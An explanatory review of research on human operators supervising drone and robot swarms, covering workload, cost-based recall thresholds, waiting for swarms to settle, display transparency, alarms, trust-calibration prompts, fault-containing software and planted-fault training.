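When drones fail and drop out, the operator has fewer to watch, but her workload may not feel lighter immediately. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and viewers then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen viewers saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm size stayed the same or changed by two between clips. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16 between clips.

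After a small decrease in swarm size, people tended to report a workload equal to or higher than that for an unchanged swarm of the same size. For example, 12 drones could feel more demanding after a clip with 14 than after another clip with 12. After a small increase, workload was usually the same or lower. Small changes had little effect on how often people named the right colour. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy tended to be worse after increases and better after decreases.

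Hunt and colleagues suggest that workload lingers after a small reduction, while a large change shocks people into a mental reset. But they had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, and the opposite happened. People may simply have rated each clip close to the previous one unless the swarm looked clearly different. The experiment was small, and they report standard errors but no statistical tests of these patterns.

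The task also differs from looking for hidden faults because the drone vanished completely. Hunt and colleagues say software could often flag such a failure automatically, and that they used the disappearance only to measure how well people keep track of many drones. If the lingering workload is real, an operator who has just lost two drones may still feel as busy as before when she should be checking the others for the same defect.

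### When a fault is likely enough to act on

Suppose the operator has looked at the map and formed an opinion about the drones. Whether she should recall them depends on the probability of a fault and on the cost of each mistake. If she recalls working drones, she loses £100 worth of flying time. If she leaves faulty drones in the air, the client loses £900 worth of photographs. Correct decisions add no cost.

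With a fault probability of p, leaving the drones in the air costs £900 × p on average, and recalling them costs £100 × (1 − p). Recall is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

where C(false alarm) is the cost of a needless recall and C(miss) is the cost of a missed fault. Here the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%.

An operator who has seen the formation loosen, and correctly puts the chance of a fault at 30%, should therefore recall the drones even though she thinks they are probably sound. Leaving them in the air would cost £270 on average, and recalling them £70. About seven in ten such recalls would be needless. Her estimate and decision are still correct, though a colleague might conclude that she distrusts the drones too much. If a needless recall instead cost nine times as much as a missed fault, the threshold would be 90%, and she should leave the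 drones in the air even if the chance of a fault were 80%.

Therefore, neither a recall nor a decision to do nothing proves that an operator's trust is poorly calibrated. To judge her trust from her actions, researchers need to know what probability she had in mind and what consequences she was trying to avoid. Differences in how people see these consequences may be one reason trust ratings did not predict when Hamdan and colleagues' participants would step in.

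The threshold also makes the low-prevalence effect look partly reasonable. If 1% of groups are faulty, the operator needs evidence 11 times as likely from a faulty group as from a sound one to reach the 10% threshold. If half are faulty, she should recall the drones unless the evidence is more than nine times as likely from a sound group. Even an ideal operator would therefore miss a larger share of faults when they were rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) likewise study the effect as a shift in how much evidence people require (response bias), not in how well they discriminate.

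People may still shift too far, and judging whether they do would require comparing their misses with the consequences. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a higher reward, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. People therefore took some account of what they would lose by missing a target. Whether they took enough account of it depends on the size of the rewards and how rare the targets were.

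Often the operator can also check before she decides. Suppose that for £20 she can have an assistant inspect the drones' photographs during the flight, and that this always reveals a fault. She should then use the cheapest of three options:

| Probability of a fault | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2% | Leave the drones in the air |
| 2.2% to 80% | Check, and recall them only if there is a fault |
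| Above 80% | Recall them without checking |

At 30%, a £20 check is much better than a recall that costs £70 on average. But a less reliable check may be worthless. If it reveals only half of all faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 30% to about 18%. This is still above the 10% threshold, so the operator should recall the drones whatever the check shows, and the £20 would be wasted. Before she pays for a check, she should ask whether any result would change her decision.

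### Waiting for a swarm to settle

The calculation so far assumes that an intervention works at once and does no harm. With a swarm, a new command can make things worse because the robots need time to agree on what to do. *Neglect benevolence* is the benefit a swarm can gain when the operator waits before giving a new command. By contrast, *neglect tolerance*, a measure used for robots that work independently, is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance suffers.

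In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) simulated 40 robots searching for 40 targets. Participants could give the swarm a new heading, but each robot misjudged it by a different amount. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. If three neighbouring robots were told to go north and set off 60° too far east, 30° too far west and 15° too far east, one round of averaging would put all three on a course 15° east of north. A larger swarm, in which each robot detects only a few others, needs more rounds.

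A swarm that is working properly scatters for the first few seconds after a command. If the operator mistakes this for a fault and commands a new heading, she introduces fresh errors and the robots have to start averaging again.

Each of the 21 participants searched under three conditions. In one, commands and pictures travelled without delay. In another, each took 10 seconds to arrive, so participants waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The third had the same delay, but the screen also predicted where each robot would be.

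| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

*Connectivity* measures how well the robots' links hold the swarm together, and it falls to zero if the swarm splits. With a delay, people gave about a third fewer commands, and connectivity was higher. Walker and colleagues attribute this to each command having longer to take effect. They take it as evidence of neglect benevolence, meaning that a swarm can do better when its operator waits before giving another command.

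However, the swarms that people left alone for longer did not find more targets. Without the prediction they found significantly fewer, probably because the delay also made them harder to steer. The researchers did not set the waiting times, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the harm done by the delay. It gives stronger support to the claim that frequent commands break up a swarm than to the claim that waiting improves a search.

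Waiting can nevertheless be the fastest way to reach a goal. Suppose a formation of drones is 200 metres wide after a turn and must narrow to 100 metres before it can follow a new course through a gap between two masts. If the operator leaves it alone, it narrows by 10 metres a second. Once she gives the new command, the drones scatter and the formation narrows by only 2 metres a second. If she gives the command at once, the formation takes 50 seconds to narrow. If she waits 5 seconds first, it takes 30 seconds in total. The best wait is 10 seconds, because the formation is then already 100 metres wide when she gives the command.

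In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that such a benefit exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the system's current state and inputs. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to give a command, because people's ability to estimate it is limited. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people decide when to order a swarm to change from one shape to another. With practice, people came close to the best timing.

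Waiting also gives the operator better evidence about faults, because drones that keep getting new commands never have time to settle. Just after a command, a loose formation might appear in 90% of degraded groups and 85% of sound ones, so seeing one raises the chance of degradation only from 5% to 5.3%, below the 10% threshold for a recall. Few sound groups are still loose after they have had time to settle, so a loose formation at that stage puts the chance back at 30%, and a recall makes sense.

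The operator can't wait indefinitely, because a robot with dead motors may be holding back the whole swarm. She needs to know how long her swarm normally takes to settle, and she should time her wait with a clock. *From One to Many* (2024) reports experiments in which people who interacted with robot swarms tended to overestimate the length of one-minute sessions and underestimate that of five-minute ones. An operator who tries to wait a minute without a clock may therefore step in too soon.

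## Displays, warnings and training that improve judgement

An operator who knows when to check her drones can still misread what she sees. Her employer could redesign the screen, add an alarm, install software that automatically limits the effects of faults, or train her better. Any of these might change her confidence without making her better at telling a faulty group from a sound one, just as the new interface for checking an AI agent's answers changed users' confidence without improving their judgement. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of 55 articles, found very little guidance on designing for such operators, so designers have to rely mostly on individual experiments.

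### Every robot, a summary or a health reading

In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared two displays for people working with simulated drones. Each participant helped four groups of 200 drones find and move to the most valuable site within reach. One display mapped every drone as a coloured dot. The other summarised each group as a single icon, with four quadrants that grew brighter as more drones entered states such as exploring or favouring a site.

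The researchers conclude that the summary improved performance and made differences in people's abilities matter less. But the value of the sites people chose did not differ significantly between displays. The two groups of 28 participants also came from different universities, so the displays may not explain every difference.

The summary would be a poor tool for finding faults. If ten of 200 drones stopped working, the number in any quadrant would change by at most 5% of the group. The same weakness applies to the ellipse, which let people predict a swarm's position as well as a full set of dots did. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) also found that people predicted less accurately when they saw only a few leader robots. If ten of 200 robots were faulty and such a display showed 20 chosen at random, it would leave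 out all the faulty ones 34% of the time.

People seem to recognize this trade-off. *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* reports a comparison of displays with 100 participants. *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) reports that people preferred heat maps for large swarms and urgent work, but views of individual drones for finding errors. People may still miss faults on the display they prefer.

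A display can report a swarm's health directly, which a map of positions does not. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which robots monitored changes in their swarm's state and a display signalled its status through pictures, sounds and vibrations. People detected and recognized 99.9% of the signals while also doing a planning task. But this figure does not measure how accurate such signals are. If the sensors picked up only 70% of faults, an operator who recognized nearly every signal would still miss about 30% of the faults.

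In the hazard experiment in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), the tablet display also showed the robots' condition. Disabled robots turned light blue and trapped ones yellow, and users could free a trapped robot by swiping near it. People kept more than half of the robots active in nearly 94% of tasks. Nobody did the task without the colours, so the experiment does not show how much they helped.

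A health reading should help an operator tell a working group from a faulty one when the robots can measure the fault, because she no longer has to infer it from their movement. It won't help with a smeared lens if no sensor checks the focus. She may also take a row of green lights as proof that nothing is wrong, which would make her overconfident.

### Showing the evidence behind a result

An interface is *transparent* if it helps the operator understand what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Hussein and colleagues studied reliability and transparency as two bases for trust in a swarm, again with 32 participants. In both cases, participants relied on the swarm more and responded faster when they trusted it more. But they rejected fewer of its wrong recommendations when their higher trust was based on reliability, and more when it was based on transparency.

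Transparency, such as showing operators the photograph behind a drone's report, can help them tell correct reports from wrong ones in a way that a good track record cannot. One operator might accept a report of a survivor because the drone's last 30 reports were right, and another because she can see a person in the photograph. Both may give the drone the same trust rating, but if it later mistakes a log for a person, only the second operator has a reason to reject the report.

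Abioye and colleagues tested whether better images help. In their simulation, 120 people directed drones that searched a park for casualties, and judged whether each image showed a person or something else. Everyone received low-quality images. One group could also request a better image, but then had to wait for a drone to fly out, take it and return.

| | Low-quality images only | Better images on request |
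|---|---|---|
| Images judged | 720 | 656 |
| Correct judgements | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Other objects reported as casualties | 113 | 37 |
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |

People dismissed fewer real casualties and also raised fewer false reports, which means that they discriminated better. If they had only become more willing to report casualties, false reports would have risen. If 60% of the images they judged showed casualties, as in the full set, d' rose from about 1.1 to about 2.2.

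People requested a better image in 311 cases and still misjudged 37 of them, 31 by dismissing a real casualty. They also judged fewer images in the time available, so the share of all casualties they found did not increase significantly. Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed about equally well, but their combined score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. A rescue service with plenty of time might reasonably prefer the group that dismissed 49 casualties to the group that dismissed 83.

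Trust in the swarm rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some increase was reasonable, since a swarm that can fetch a better image is more useful. But the images showed the ground, not the condition of the drones. The survey operator would get a similar benefit from opening photographs to look for a smeared lens, but not to look for a weak motor.

### False alarms and missed faults

With alarms, an operator doesn't have to watch every robot. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, had people run a simulated search and rescue with no alarms, with all current alarms displayed, or with only the most important one displayed. People who saw all the alarms noticed both failed robots and victims on camera faster, but they did not search more ground or find more victims.

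Slides by Sycara (2016) list the failures that people had to deal with in a related experiment. A robot could get stuck, obey commands two or three seconds late, send a frozen camera picture or stop updating its position on the map. Software can check each robot separately for these failures. Chien and colleagues note that an abnormal state is much harder to define for a whole team. In a flock, a healthy drone may slow down to stay with a faulty neighbour, and an alarm for slow drones would then go off for both. An alarm based on clusters of dots would also go off wrongly when a healthy flock splits around a mast.

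Engineers also have to decide how readily an alarm should sound. Suppose 5% of drone groups are degraded and the engineers can choose between two settings:

| | Sensitive alarm | Cautious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded groups that set it off | 95% | 60% |
| Sound groups that set it off | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of degradation when it sounds | 20% | 76% |
| Chance of degradation when it is silent | 0.3% | 2.1% |

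Both settings have a d' of about 2.5, so choosing between them means choosing a response bias. Silence from the sensitive alarm is excellent evidence that the group is sound, but four out of five of its warnings are false. The cautious alarm is right in most of its warnings, but it misses two in five degraded groups.

With the costs in the earlier example, where a £20 check always reveals a fault, the operator should check the drones whenever either alarm sounds. But after weeks of false warnings, she may start to ignore some. If she ignores a random half of the sensitive alarm's warnings, she will catch about 48% of degraded groups, compared with 60% if she answered every warning from the cautious alarm.

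In the earlier experiment with eight gauges, false alarms did more than missed faults to reduce both compliance with warnings and reliance on the alarm's silence. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, because they give the operator reason to doubt the next warning, while missed faults should reduce reliance and make her watch the drones more closely. Because false alarms can reduce both, an operator who is tired of them may also stop trusting the alarm's silence and spend her time checking groups that have a 0.3% chance of being degraded.

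### Prompting people who rely too much

Operators can also ignore accurate information about reliability. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a system that checks for this and prompts the user. The experiment used one simulated drone, not a group. Participants flew it along a road, and at each checkpoint they could let it look for potholes or inspect the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and an on-screen meter always showed its current reliability.

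The system treated a person as relying too much on the drone when both of these conditions held:

- The person trusted the drone's inspection more than their own.
- The person's own inspection was in fact more accurate than the drone's.

The system could not observe trust, so it treated a person's choice to use the drone as a sign of the first condition. The researchers assumed that the second condition held whenever the weather was bad. The results later supported this, as people were right in about 86% of their own inspections in bad weather. A prompt appeared if someone chose the drone in bad weather and had done the same at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

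Four groups each received a different prompt: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no prompt.

| Prompt | Own inspections, good weather | Own inspections, bad weather | Correct answers, bad weather | d', bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% | 0.52 |
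| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% | 0.54 |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% | 0.92 |

People without a prompt hardly changed their behaviour when the weather worsened, even though they could hear a thunderstorm and see the meter fall. Lack of time does not explain this, because the researchers estimated that an inspection took 15 seconds by hand and 10 by drone, and the time limit left room for 14 of the 22 inspections by hand. A correct, visible health reading can therefore be useless if the operator does not connect it with the decision she is making. The written message may have worked best because it referred directly to that decision.

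The message group had a significantly higher d' than the group without prompts, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The final groups were also small (18 to 29 people) because 78 of the 194 participants flew off the route and did not finish enough inspections.

The higher d' measures the combined performance of the person and the drone. If people in the message group did 63% of inspections themselves at 86% accuracy and left 37% to the drone at 50%, the combined accuracy should have been 73%, and it was actually 72%. The message evidently led people to use the drone less, but the results give no sign that it made them better at spotting potholes.

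The system could give good advice only because the researchers had set the drone's reliability. If a smeared lens had made the drone less accurate without affecting the meter, the system would have kept treating reliance on the drone as justified. Prompts also appeared only when inspecting by hand was the better choice, so the experiment cannot show whether people reconsidered the evidence or would have obeyed a mistaken prompt just as readily.

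### When software contains the fault

In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, Pang and Liu (2020) used six simulated drones to test Trust-R, a method that corrects the swarm's behaviour rather than the operator's judgement. The usual averaging rule weights all neighbours equally, but Trust-R gives less weight to those that people distrust. Pang and Liu recommend trust scores of 1 for a trusted robot, 0.5 for a faulty one and 0 for a failed one. They combine the scores of each pair of robots and reduce the result further if one has failed.

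A working drone that flies close to one working neighbour and one failed one would give itself and the working neighbour a value of 1 each, and the failed neighbour 0.2. The failed drone's share is then 0.2 out of 2.2, or 9%, compared with 33% under the usual rule. If the failed drone slides sideways at 3 metres per second, the first drone picks up 0.27 metres per second of drift at the next step, instead of 1 metre per second.

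In one of the two simulated tasks, the failed drone had turned the swarm 40° off course and left it 20.6 metres from its target. With Trust-R's correction, the swarm was 3° off course and ended 2 metres away. Viewers' average trust roughly doubled in both tasks, reaching 4.08 out of 5 in the second.

However, Trust-R needs a trust score for each robot, and Pang and Liu expect the operator to help supply it by identifying the faulty ones. In the first task, only 11% of viewers picked out the failed drone, while 51% found its part of the formation. If an operator marked the working neighbour as failed and the failed one as trusted, the drone between them would pick up 1.36 metres per second of drift, more than under the usual rule.

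When the faulty drone loses its influence, viewers' higher trust is better calibrated to the swarm's performance, because the swarm reaches its target, but not to the condition of the drones, since one of the six still has a bad motor. Viewers were less likely to report a fault after the correction, although the faulty drone was still flying. In the second task, the severity of the fault affected their trust in the uncorrected swarm but made no detectable difference once the software had contained the fault.

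A hidden fault matters when the swarm needs its spare drones. Suppose the next job requires five working drones, and each working drone has a 5% chance of failing. A swarm with six working drones has a 3% chance of ending up with too few. If one of the six has already failed, the chance is 23%, yet the two swarms may look the same on the operator's screen.

In an earlier experiment, Liu, Cai and colleagues (*Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, 2019) found that correction raised trust to a level between those for a faulty swarm and a normal one. Partial trust might be appropriate for a swarm that works but has less spare capacity, though viewers may just have noticed that it still flew less well than a normal one. A designer could address the problem more directly by showing the operator which drone the software has isolated, since the software already has that information.

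### Feedback and planted faults

Operators may judge better if they find out afterwards which groups were faulty. Such feedback may have helped the people who supervised coding agents fix more hidden defects, but there is little comparable evidence for swarms. Roundtree and colleagues note that most experiments on swarm displays used training only to teach people the controls and did not compare training methods.

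Feedback at work is also often one-sided. If engineers inspect only the 20 missions that the operator flagged in the earlier example, she learns about her 12 false alarms but not about the 12 faults she missed. She may conclude that she worries too much and become more reluctant to flag missions. If the engineers also inspected 20 of the other 80 missions, chosen at random, they would find about three missed faults. That would give her reason to be less confident about the missions she passes and let her study what she had overlooked.

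When faults are rare, operators learn slowly even from complete feedback. If 1% of missions have a fault, an operator needs about 2,000 missions to see 20 with faults. Airport screeners have a similar problem because few bags contain weapons. Some X-ray machines therefore insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and afterwards tell the screener that the image was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* treats such planted targets as a way to reduce the share of rare targets that people miss.

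A planted fault gives the operator practice and lets her employer score her judgement against a known answer. If engineers planted faults in another 9% of missions, she would see 20 faults in about 200 missions. But if the low-prevalence effect is mainly a shift in response bias, as Caruso and colleagues treat it, more frequent faults should mainly make her more willing to flag a fault, which would also increase false alarms. To improve her discrimination, the feedback would have to show her how the faulty group differed from a sound one.

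Planted faults could also lead the operator to overestimate how often real faults occur. Suppose 1% of groups are degraded, and a loose formation is eight times as likely in a degraded group as in a sound one. If she sees a loose formation, the chance that the group is degraded is 7%. But if the tests have led her to expect faults in 10% of missions, she will put the chance at 47%. With the earlier costs and no way to check first, she would recall the drones when she should leave them flying. Telling her how many faults are planted would help, and so would revealing each test before she acts on it.

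The luggage method would transfer fairly easily to the drones' photographs. Software could blur copies of a few photographs and record whether the operator noticed. If she missed them, her employer would also need to know whether she had opened them, because an operator who doesn't look at the photographs needs a different remedy from one who looks but misses the blur. Similarly, a manager of software agents could receive a copy of a report with a wrong price inserted, as long as nobody acted on the copy.

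Testing a drone operator with a fake weak motor is harder than testing an X-ray screener with a fake knife. An X-ray machine can add a knife to a picture without changing anything else in the bag, but a drone that slows down also changes how its neighbours move. Moving only one dot on the map would produce a pattern that no real fault produces, and the operator might learn to recognize the test. Engineers could instead show her recordings of flights in which a drone had a weak motor, or simulate the whole swarm's response. Slowing a drone during a real survey would be the most realistic test, but it would put the survey at risk and might hide a real fault that occurred at the same time.
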